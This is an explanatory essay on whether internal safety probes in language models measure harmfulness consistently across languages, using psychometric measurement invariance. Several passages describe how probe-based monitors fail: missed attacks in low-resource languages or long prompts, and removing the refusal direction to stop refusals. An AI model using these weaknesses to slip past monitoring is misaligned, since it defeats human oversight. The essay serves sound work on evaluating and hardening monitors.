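# Whether Internal Safety Probes Measure the Same Thing Across Languages

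## What safety probes and lenses read, and why language might matter

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to score the text for some property, such as how harmful a user's request is. Companies and researchers use these scores to monitor models. The model computes the numbers anyway, so scoring them takes little extra computation. Researchers build and test most probes in English, but the models accept dozens of languages. A probe will return a score for a prompt in any of them, whether or not the score measures the same property as it does in English.

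Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How can I get into my neighbour's email account without them knowing?", and a harmfulness probe scores the request 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another user asks the same thing in Swahili, *Ninawezaje kuingia kwenye akaunti ya barua pepe ya jirani yangu bila yeye kujua?*, and the probe scores it 0.41. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 would flag only the English request. The gap could reflect a difference between the two requests, or the probe could be measuring something different in each language.

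The two email requests might differ in meaning. When native speakers checked the machine-translated Swahili prompts used in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), they found grammatical errors, inconsistent tenses and wrong word choices, including a poor rendering of "comfort zone". Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct every translation before making any comparisons. If a careful bilingual reader confirms that the two requests match, the gap arises somewhere between the text and the score. Psychologists have the same worry about translated questionnaires. They say an instrument has measurement invariance if it gives equal cases the same distribution of scores in every language. To see how a probe could fail that standard, we need to know what it takes as input.

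### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (its embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and keeps 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. The 3,584 numbers for one token at one layer are called an activation.

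Each layer adds to the activation it receives and does not overwrite it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell.$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) term transforms the information accumulated at each token separately. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to.

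Each activation a probe reads is a single sum. By the middle layers, the same 3,584 numbers may carry information about the text's topic, grammar, tone, language and perhaps harmfulness, with no labels to distinguish them.

A prompt has many tokens, so whoever builds a probe must also choose which tokens to read. In typical chat models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) read the last token for this reason in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*. Other researchers average over all the tokens.

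### Two ways to make a linear probe

Both common methods start with a set of prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The researcher runs each prompt through the model and saves the activation at a chosen layer.

Logistic regression then looks for one weight per number in the activation, plus an offset $b$, and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means adjusting the weights and the offset to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. There is an obvious danger of overfitting. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, fitted their probe on 450 English prompts, far fewer than the 3,584 weights. With that many weights, some setting will fit almost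 any labels, even random ones. They therefore penalised large weights, and they scored each English prompt with a probe fitted on the others.

The alternative, difference of means, needs no fitting at all. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, average the activations of the harmful prompts, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract:

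$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

The division only sets the length of $v$ to 1. The score of a new prompt is $h \cdot v$, its position along the line from the harmless average towards the harmful one. In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, if harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (2, 1), the difference is (2, 0), the direction is (1, 0), and a prompt's score is its first number. A natural cut-off is 3, halfway between the two average scores.

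Logistic regression and difference of means both produce a direction in activation space. Logistic regression can discount activation values that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which difference of means cannot do. Its output is also on a probability scale, while the output of difference of means depends on the scale of the model's activations. Neither method tests what the direction represents. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can do well by picking up a feature that merely accompanies the target in the training examples, and that even when the information is present, the model may never use it.

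### From a score to a flag

A monitor's operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every request that scores above it. Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags three of the four harmful requests, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last harmful request but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

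AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The nine requests make 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

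AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when a monitor has stopped working. If we halve all nine scores, the AUROC is still 0.85, but no score reaches 0.5, so the monitor flags nobody.

An operator who reads scores as probabilities also needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the requests that score near 0.8 should be harmful. A crude check is to compare the average score with the share of requests that are harmful, which is 44% here. The nine original scores average 0.46, which is close to that share, but the halved scores average 0.23, which is far below it.

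Real probes can also do well on one of these measures and poorly on others. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious damage. Their best designs reached an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a threshold that held false positives to 1%, the probes caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases, and their scores were consistently too low relative to the labels. A 1% limit is not especially strict, since a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would still raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

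### What people use probes for

Safety probes mainly target harmful requests, upcoming refusals, deception by the model, and harmful plans the model has not yet written out. The first two are different properties, though they are easy to confuse because a well-trained model usually refuses harmful requests. Balani and Panda cite earlier work showing that a model can represent a prompt as harmless and refuse it anyway, or represent it as harmful and comply. A probe for one property is therefore a poor substitute for a probe for the other, especially when the model's refusals are unreliable.

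A lens translates an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary instead of a score, typically using the same steps the model uses to choose its next token. The result is a ranked list of tokens, which someone can check partway through a computation for signs of, say, a plan. An advantage over probes is that nobody has to list the target properties in advance, but the output needs interpretation. Lenses also work token by token, which can make the output ambiguous. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism": if only the fragment "photo" shows up, nobody can tell whether the activation concerns photoperiodism or another word that starts the same way.

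Google now runs misuse probes on the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research that informed them, which studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model check each prompt. The two can also be combined, so that the probe decides the clear cases and the language model checks only the doubtful ones, which made up about 8% of the total in one of the paper's set-ups.

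Their choice of threshold relied heavily on judgement. They minimised a weighted sum of errors, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent security questions that resemble attacks 2. Real attacks are rare, so a monitor that often flagged ordinary users would be intolerable even if it missed few attacks.

The same work shows that changes in the input can make a probe less reliable. A simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% at the same threshold when the attack sat inside a very long prompt full of ordinary code. The attacks were no less harmful, but the averaging had diluted them. Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe that largely fixed this, and tested them on nine sets of prompts that differ in length, number of turns and style of attack, though none of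 the sets isolates the language of the input.

### How language gets into an activation

Language could plausibly matter as much as length, and it can affect the model at several stages, starting with the tokenizer. Balani and Panda counted how many tokens a translated prompt needs for each word of the English original. With Qwen's tokenizer, the figure is 1.07 for Mandarin, 5.16 for Amharic and 8.19 for Telugu. The count also depends on the model, since the tokenizer of Aya Expanse, another open multilingual model, needs 8.06 for Amharic. A Telugu request reaches the first layer in many small pieces, which the model has to assemble before it can represent what the request is about. Balani and Panda hypothesize that this may weaken the harmfulness signal at the last token.

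A model trained on little Swahili may also fail to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a direct test, in which models had to summarise in English the goal of a harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when it was in one of four lower-resource languages. For the two email requests, a score of 0.41 could therefore be an accurate reading of a model that never worked out what the user wanted. Even if the requests matched and the probe worked correctly, an operator looking for the user's intent would still miss it.

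An activation can also carry components that mark the language itself, regardless of topic. In the toy model, suppose Swahili text shifts every activation by (−1.5, 2). The average harmful prompt moves from (4, 1) to (2.5, 3), and the average harmless one from (2, 1) to (0.5, 3). The gap between them along the probe's direction is still 2, so the probe ranks Swahili prompts as well as English ones. But the average harmful prompt now scores 2.5, below the threshold of 3, so the monitor misses it. A new threshold for Swahili would fix this, but it would not help if the language also shrank the gap or turned it into a direction the probe does not measure. In practice, much of the difficulty is telling these cases apart.

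The last route is safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse. Oppong and colleagues note that developers do this largely in English. A model might then represent a Swahili request as harmful but not refuse it as it would in English. Aziz and colleagues point out that when a model answers a harmful request in a language like Swahili, its output alone cannot show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and failed to act. A probe that predicts refusals would give a low score in both cases, correctly predicting that the model would not refuse but failing to detect that the request was harmful.

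### Resource tiers

Researchers usually summarise these differences by sorting languages into rough resource tiers, based on how much training text exists for each. Developers rarely publish what their models trained on, so researchers use proxies. Aziz and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1%, such as English, Chinese and Japanese, are high-resource. Those between 0.1% and 1%, such as Arabic, Korean and Hindi, are medium-resource. Those below 0.1%, such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, are low-resource.

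Other studies define resource tiers differently. Balani and Panda classify languages by a translation model's training data, and also place Hindi in the middle tier. Li and colleagues use only two classes, high and low, and put Hindi in the low one. A finding about "low-resource languages" can therefore concern different languages in different papers. A language's tier also doesn't determine how a particular model handles it. Qwen's tokenizer uses 5.34 tokens per English word for Hindi, slightly more than for Amharic, even though Hindi is one tier higher.

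## What it means for a probe to measure the same thing in two languages

A language's resource tier gives a rough idea of where an English probe might fail. To check whether it has failed, we need an exact statement of measurement invariance, the standard that psychometricians (psychologists who study measurement) apply to translated questionnaires. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, calls a score $X$ measurement invariant if

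$$F(X \mid \text{construct}, \text{group}) = F(X \mid \text{construct}),$$

a definition he credits to Mellenbergh. The construct is whatever the score should measure, here the harmfulness of a request. $F$ is the distribution of the score, so once you know how harmful a prompt is, learning its language shouldn't help you guess its score.

The definition does not require equal averages. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) stresses that invariance makes scores comparable, not necessarily equal. If Swahili users sent more harmful requests than English users, an invariant probe would give Swahili traffic a higher average score. Equal averages can also mislead, because a fault in the measurement may cancel a real difference.

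Invariance also depends on how we draw the groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but stop being invariant when we split each sex by age. Similarly, a probe that works equally well in standard English and standard Swahili could fail on Swahili in text-message spelling.

### Prompts as test takers

In a school exam, different groups of people answer the items. With a probe, prompts correspond to the people, languages to the groups, and the probe to an item. The language model is part of the measuring instrument.

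In most psychometric work on language models, by contrast, the model takes the test. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested nine models with seven questionnaires in two languages. It recommends treating language as an experimental condition rather than assuming that translations are equivalent, which is good advice for probes too.

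Factor analysis, the standard tool for testing invariance, is used to infer a construct from how scores on several test items vary together. A single probe counts as only one item, so the analysis needs several probes, each of which scores every prompt. These could come from different layers or from different sets of labelled prompts.

Testing whether probes all measure one construct generally takes at least four probes. If the construct's scale is fixed, each probe has a slope and a noise variance to estimate, so $P$ probes have $2P$ unknowns. Their scores give $P(P+1)/2$ variances and covariances. With three probes, that is six numbers for six unknowns, so the one-construct model always fits, barring odd cases. Four probes give ten numbers for eight unknowns, which leaves two to check the model against.

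### The linear case

Most safety probes are linear, so we can work out where a language could interfere. Let $z$ be how harmful a prompt is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for clearly harmful, and suppose the activation for a prompt in language $L$ is

$$h = m_L + a_L z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $m_L$ is the average activation for harmless prompts in that language, and $a_L$ is how the activation changes as harmfulness goes from 0 to 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that varies between prompts, such as topic and length. Real activations may not be this tidy, but the model is good enough to show the main ways a probe can fail. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, and substituting for $h$ gives

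$$w \cdot h + b = \underbrace{(w \cdot m_L + b)}_{\text{intercept}} + \underbrace{(w \cdot a_L)}_{\text{slope}}\, z + \underbrace{w \cdot \varepsilon}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Psychometricians use the same equation for a questionnaire item. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give it as $X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$, where $\xi$ is a person's true level of the trait. They call the slope $\lambda_i$ a factor loading.

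The intercept depends on the language only through $w \cdot m_L$, so a language can move activations a long way without affecting the score if it moves them at right angles to $w$. In the toy model, Swahili shifts every activation by (−1.5, 2). This lowers the score of a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ by 1.5 points but doesn't change the score of a probe with $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, because $-1.5 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.6 = 0$. With the same model and texts, only the second probe has the same intercept in both languages, so we can call a model's representation "invariant" only with respect to a particular probe.

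The slope can shrink in two ways. The vector $a_L$ may be shorter, meaning that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts less in that language. Or $a_L$ may be as long as in English but point in a different direction. If it is 60 degrees from the English direction, the slope halves. A new probe trained in that language could recover the loss if the direction has changed, but not if the vector is only shorter and the noise is the same.

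For a logistic probe, all this applies to the total that goes into $\sigma$. The scores of 0.92 and 0.41 for the English and Swahili email requests correspond to totals of 2.44 and −0.36, a gap of 2.8. We can't tell from that gap alone whether the intercept or the slope has changed, but a matched pair of harmless requests would help. If the Swahili version again had a total 2.8 lower, a change in the intercept would be more likely, and if the two totals were the same, a change in the slope would be. We would need many such pairs, because each score includes noise.

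The standard levels of invariance follow from the terms of this equation:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same items measure the same construct in every group. For a single probe, a minimal version is a positive slope in every language.
- **Metric invariance** means that the slopes are also equal.
- **Scalar invariance** adds equal intercepts.
- **Strict invariance** adds equal noise variances.

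Even the configural level can fail. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained a separate probe in each of 17 languages to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. On new sentences in the same language, the probes for Turkish (49.3%) and Arabic (49.7%) did no better than guessing, and those for Hindi (37.5%) and Urdu (43.3%) did worse than guessing. Sixteen of the 17 probes had the same number of training pairs, so having less data than the others does not explain these four failures. Rahbar points out that showing a probe measures something is different from showing two probes measure it equally well. The first has not been shown for these four languages, so the second cannot be tested yet.

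### An example with three languages

Suppose the noise in the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and the monitor flags anything above 2. In English, harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones 4, so the intercept is 0 and the slope is 4. Language A has the same slope as English but an intercept 1.5 lower. Language B has the same intercept as English but half the slope. A threshold is balanced when the share of harmful prompts missed equals the share of harmless prompts flagged. In each language, this threshold is halfway between the two averages.

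| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Average score, harmful | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| True positives at threshold 2 | 97.7% | 69% | 50% |
| False positives at threshold 2 | 2.3% | 0.02% | 2.3% |
| Balanced threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True positives there | 97.7% | 97.7% | 84% |
| False positives there | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% |

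In Language A, the monitor misses almost a third of harmful prompts, although its AUROC is the same as in English. Moving the threshold to 0.5 fixes this completely. No threshold fixes the monitor in Language B. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it still misses 16% of harmful prompts and flags 16% of harmless ones.

It is tempting to conclude that AUROC detects changes in slope. It doesn't quite. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is normal, with mean $\lambda$ (the slope) and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, where $s$ is the SD of the noise. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive,

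$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of slope to noise matters. If Language B had half the noise as well as half the slope, its AUROC would be 0.998, the same as in English, and the monitor would still catch only 50% of harmful prompts at a threshold of 2.

If the intercept and slope stay the same as in English but the noise doubles, the AUROC also falls to 0.92. At the English threshold, the monitor then catches 84% of harmful prompts and flags 16% of harmless ones, the same rates as Language B at its own best threshold. So an AUROC of 0.92 may come from a smaller slope or from more noise, and telling which requires looking at the averages and spreads of the scores.

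### Which uses need which level

Whether this matters depends on how a team uses the score. A team that sorts its Swahili prompts by score and reads the top hundred only needs the probe to rank those prompts well, so a respectable AUROC in Swahili is enough. The probe's slope and intercept do not need to match those for English. The same is true of a monitor with a separate threshold for each language, provided there are enough labelled prompts to set each threshold.

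Comparing effects between languages requires metric invariance, meaning that the slope relating the probe's score to measured harmfulness is the same in each language. Suppose the slope is 4 in English and 2 in Language B, and wrapping a request in a fictional story lowers its score by 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Language B. Both changes correspond to a drop of 0.2 in measured harmfulness, but someone who compared the raw scores would conclude that the story had half the effect in Language B.

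Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. If 10% of the traffic is harmful in all three languages, the average score is 0.4 in English, −1.1 in Language A and 0.2 in Language B. A dashboard showing these averages would wrongly suggest that harmful requests are most common in English. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same rule to research on language models, stating that differences between groups in average scores are uninterpretable until researchers have demonstrated scalar invariance, or its equivalent for items with ordered answers.

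Using a single threshold across languages requires more than scalar invariance. The doubled-noise language satisfies scalar invariance and still has seven times as many false positives as English. Strict invariance also requires the noise to be equal, but psychometric advice conflicts on whether it matters. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies don't test it, because it has no direct consequences for comparing averages or associations. Meredith calls it essential for anyone who uses tests to make practical decisions. If scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of selection. Safety monitors are closer to Meredith's case, since they turn a score into a decision about a particular request.

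At very low false-positive rates, even equal noise variances may not be enough, because Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution, not only its variance. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of harmless English prompts. If harmless scores in another language have the same average and SD but a heavier tail (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled), the same threshold would flag about 0.6% of harmless prompts in that language. Even an invariant score can be miscalibrated when read as a probability in languages where harmful requests are more or less common than in English.

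### How psychologists test for invariance

The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits one model to the scores from all groups at once. In the notation of Leitgöb and colleagues, the average scores in group $g$ and their covariances are

$$\mu_g = \nu_g + \Lambda_g \alpha_g, \qquad \Sigma_g = \Lambda_g \psi_g \Lambda_g' + \Theta_g.$$

Here $\nu_g$ holds the intercepts, $\Lambda_g$ the slopes and $\Theta_g$ the noise variances, while $\alpha_g$ and $\psi_g$ are the average and variance of the construct itself. With four probes and two languages, an analyst would first let each language have its own slopes and intercepts, and check that the model fits in both. She would then force the slopes to be equal across languages and refit, and do the same for the intercepts, since a wrong constraint makes the fit worse.

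It is hard to decide how much a constraint can worsen the model's fit before it should be rejected. The traditional chi-square test checks whether the fit worsens by more than chance would produce, but with enough data it rejects constraints over differences too small to matter. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that other measures of fit depend much less on sample size. The most popular is the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one that treats the items as unrelated. A perfect score is 1, and a common rule accepts a constraint if it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01.

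Other indices have their own cutoffs. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about children's teeth, also allowed a change of 0.015 in the RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom. For the SRMR, roughly the average gap between the observed and predicted correlations, it allowed 0.030 when testing slopes and 0.010 when testing intercepts. The paper acknowledged that there is no consensus on any of these cutoffs.

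Researchers have good reasons for disagreeing about cut-offs. Meade and colleagues found that a limit of 0.002 on the change in CFI, a fifth of the usual limit, worked well in their simulations. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* argues against any universal cut-off, because the size of a typical change depends on the model and the data, and proposes simulating cut-offs for each case instead. Published conclusions also vary with the choice of criterion. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed psychological studies and found that those reporting alternative fit indices such as the CFI tended to report higher levels of invariance. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers often fail to test the starting model properly, in which case it hardly matters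 how little the later constraints worsen its fit.

Exact equality rarely survives in surveys of many countries, and there is little reason to expect better from probes in thirty languages. Leitgöb and colleagues describe several ways to relax it:

- **Partial invariance** requires equal slopes and intercepts for at least two items and lets the others differ.
- **Bayesian approximate invariance** allows small differences everywhere. The analyst might assume in advance that differences between groups have a variance of 0.01, which puts about 95% of them within 0.2 of zero.
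- **Alignment** keeps the fit of the unconstrained model and looks for the group averages and variances that leave the least non-invariance to explain. It assumes that most slopes and intercepts really are equal.

All these methods can mistake a bias shared by every probe for a real difference between the prompts. Suppose four probes each have a slope of 4, and Swahili lowers all four scores by 1.5 for equally harmful prompts. The factor model can fit this drop perfectly with unchanged intercepts by estimating the Swahili prompts as 0.375 less harmful on average, since $4 \times 0.375 = 1.5$. The analyst would then report scalar invariance and wrongly conclude that the Swahili prompts were less harmful. Such a shift is quite plausible when all the probes read the same model, because anything Swahili adds to the residual stream at an early layer can carry through to every later one. The probes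 may also share other errors, which would violate the usual assumption in factor analysis that the items' errors are independent.

Using prompts that people have already labeled as harmful or harmless solves this problem. If the Swahili prompts are faithful translations of the English ones, their average harmfulness is the same, so it cannot explain a difference in average scores. With labels, a single probe is enough. The change in intercept is the average score of harmless prompts in Swahili minus the average in English. The change in slope is the gap between the harmful and harmless averages in Swahili minus the same gap in English. The changes in intercept and slope are −1.5 and 0 for Language A, and 0 and −2 for Language B. Comparing the spread of scores within each label gives the change in noise. An auditor can then convert all three changes into missed attacks and false alarms, which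 are much easier to judge than a drop of 0.01 in the CFI.

### Objections to borrowing from psychometrics

One could object that relying on labels is no longer psychometrics, because psychologists have to infer traits like intelligence or extraversion from test answers, whereas safety researchers have prompts already labeled as harmful or harmless. If harmfulness is just that label, measurement invariance only means that probe scores have the same distribution in every language among harmful prompts, and likewise among harmless ones. Machine-learning fairness researchers call a version of this condition for classifiers equalized odds.

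Prompts with the same label are not all equally harmful, so conditioning on the label is not quite the same as conditioning on the construct, though the two nearly coincide for yes-or-no labels. Suppose the harmful prompts in an English test set have $z = 1$, while those in the Swahili set are milder, with $z = 0.6$. An invariant probe with a slope of 4 would give the Swahili prompts an average of 2.4 instead of 4. If we used the label in place of $z$, the slope would appear to have fallen by 40%. Because the psychometric definition conditions on the construct, we should check whether the prompts are equally harmful before concluding that the probe works differently in Swahili. Labels can also vary between languages if annotators in different countries use different thresholds for calling a prompt harmful.

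Sühr and colleagues make a more basic objection to giving language models human personality and intelligence tests, because it is unclear whether the models have the traits being tested. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the arm has no pulse. Probes for harmful requests don't have this problem, because harmfulness depends on the text and what someone could do with it, and people can judge that without settling anything about the model's nature. Predicting refusals mostly avoids the problem too, since we can check whether the model then refuses. The objection still has some force for deception, because labelling a statement as deceptive involves a claim about the model.

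Factor analysis needs many different respondents, and a language model may count as only one. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher randomness settings, unless they assigned the models personas or fixed the first answer. Probes avoid this problem because the respondents are prompts, and researchers can vary thousands of prompts as much as they like. But ten thousand prompts through one model provide evidence about that model, and a conclusion about probes in general would need many models.

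Rahbar also tested whether adding a probe's direction from one language to the model's activations made the model prefer grammatical sentences in another, and whether this worked less well between more distant languages. Treating the 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages as independent made the decline with distance look highly significant (p = 0.0006). Treating the languages as the units of analysis raised the p-value to 0.155, which is almost no evidence of a decline. Similarly, a study of a safety probe in five languages has a sample size of five for claims about languages in general, however many prompts it uses in each.

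Ordinary multi-group analysis assumes that the groups are independent samples, but each Swahili prompt may be a translation of an English one. Perdomo (2011), in *The Effect of Between Group Dependence on Measurement Equivalence/Invariance Tests*, simulated this kind of dependence in tests of equal slopes. The dependence made no practical difference to the chi-square test or the estimated slopes, but it affected tests based on the other fit indices to varying degrees, which is another reason not to rely on the CFI here. Perdomo didn't test intercepts, so the chi-square result may not hold for them.

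With a single labelled probe, pairing is an advantage because the analyst can subtract each English score from its Swahili counterpart's, which cancels whatever the two have in common. If the noise has an SD of 1 in each language and a correlation of 0.8 within pairs, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.06 for a shift in the intercept, compared with 0.14 for two unrelated sets of 100 prompts. The analysis only needs to account for the pairing, for example by resampling whole pairs when computing a confidence interval.

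Some psychometricians question how much invariance matters, even for questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, summarises one dispute. Welzel, who created a widely used index of emancipative values, rejects strict invariance requirements. Meuleman and colleagues reply that violating them distorts the conclusions of real studies. *To Check or Not to Check?* argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measure. On that view, there is no reason six questions about self-image should work identically for men and women, and differences between items may be part of what the scale measures.

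I don't think the "not necessary" half applies to a monitor with one threshold. Whatever we decide about validity, a monitor that catches 97.7% of harmful requests in English and 69% in Language A gives people who write in Language A less protection. Meredith called invariance an idealisation that nobody can finally establish in practice, so it makes more sense to ask how far a probe departs from invariance and what the consequences are than whether it passes.

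The claim that invariance is not sufficient is harder to dismiss. Suppose a probe responds only to violent vocabulary, and does so equally in every language. If the frequency of violent words in harmful requests is the same across languages, and so is their frequency in harmless requests, the probe will pass every test of invariance. But in every language it will also flag a question about a murder in a novel and miss a polite request for help stealing someone's savings.

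## Checking first that the probe measures its target in English

We need to know what a probe measures in English before we can tell whether it measures the same thing in another language. Comparing languages won't expose a probe that reacts to violent vocabulary in all of them, and other faults can make a probe fail on a sound translation. For example, the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a popular English test set, all end in a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca, which researchers often use alongside it, usually don't. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, stripped the final punctuation from every prompt because a classifier could otherwise separate the two sets almost perfectly from that alone. If a probe had learned this cue and a tester translated the prompts into Thai, which does not normally use full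 stops, the probe would fail, and the tester might conclude that the model represents harm differently in Thai.

### What to write down before testing

A tester should start by writing down what the probe is meant to measure, where the labels come from, and which token position and layer the probe reads, because changing any of these can produce a different probe. For a harmfulness probe, the tester might write that a request is harmful if a competent answer would help someone cause serious harm, that two annotators label requests using a written policy, and that the probe reads layer 16 at the last token of the user's message.

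Labels need checking because they often come from other language models. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Fujitsu Research, reports two mistakes in its own pipeline. The team once used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 both to label the data and as a baseline, so the baseline scored a perfect AUROC by construction. A loading error also replaced prompts with placeholder text, and a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the placeholders.

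A probe's direction can depend heavily on which token positions it reads. At the same layer of four chat models, Llorente-Saguer read activations in two ways, by taking the largest value of each number across the prompt's tokens and by taking the last token only. The two resulting harm directions were about 73° apart, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet each direction had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations read the other way. A tester therefore can't use a high AUROC to determine which of two quite different directions they have.

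Text placed just before the reading position can also change the probe's accuracy. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and read the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points out of 100. Asking it to classify the message as A or B, without explaining the labels, raised the average by 3.6 points. A reminder to read the message carefully barely changed the average, but it lowered the AUROC on one attack dataset from 83 to 63. The tester should record the exact wording of any such instruction.

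### Harmful requests, refusals and unsafe responses

The intended target of a safety probe is often unclear, because "safety" can refer to three different things: whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether the model's response will be unsafe.

| Case | Harmful request? | Refusal? | Unsafe response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses to explain how to build a bomb | Yes | Yes | No |
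| Model gives working instructions for a bomb | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model misunderstands the request and describes a cake | Yes | No | No |
| Model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process | No | Yes | No |

If the model refuses every harmful prompt in a training set and answers every harmless one, the labels for harmfulness and refusal are identical, and nobody can tell which one the probe learned. The third case is easy to forget in English, but it could be common in a language the model understands poorly.

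The best-known safety direction is the one Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found by difference of means in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Removing it from the activations largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers have often used the same direction to measure harmfulness, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this is a mistake.

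Zhao and colleagues sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting markers that follow the instruction. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the input, activations for the accepted harmful requests were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. So the activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

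They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They gave the model a harmless request, such as making a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the online write-up objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting words that express refusal. A probe built on it might then track stock refusal phrases rather than a decision not to help.

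Llorente-Saguer's results also support the separation. Removing the refusal direction from models' weights changed the AUROC for detecting harmful requests by at most 0.003.

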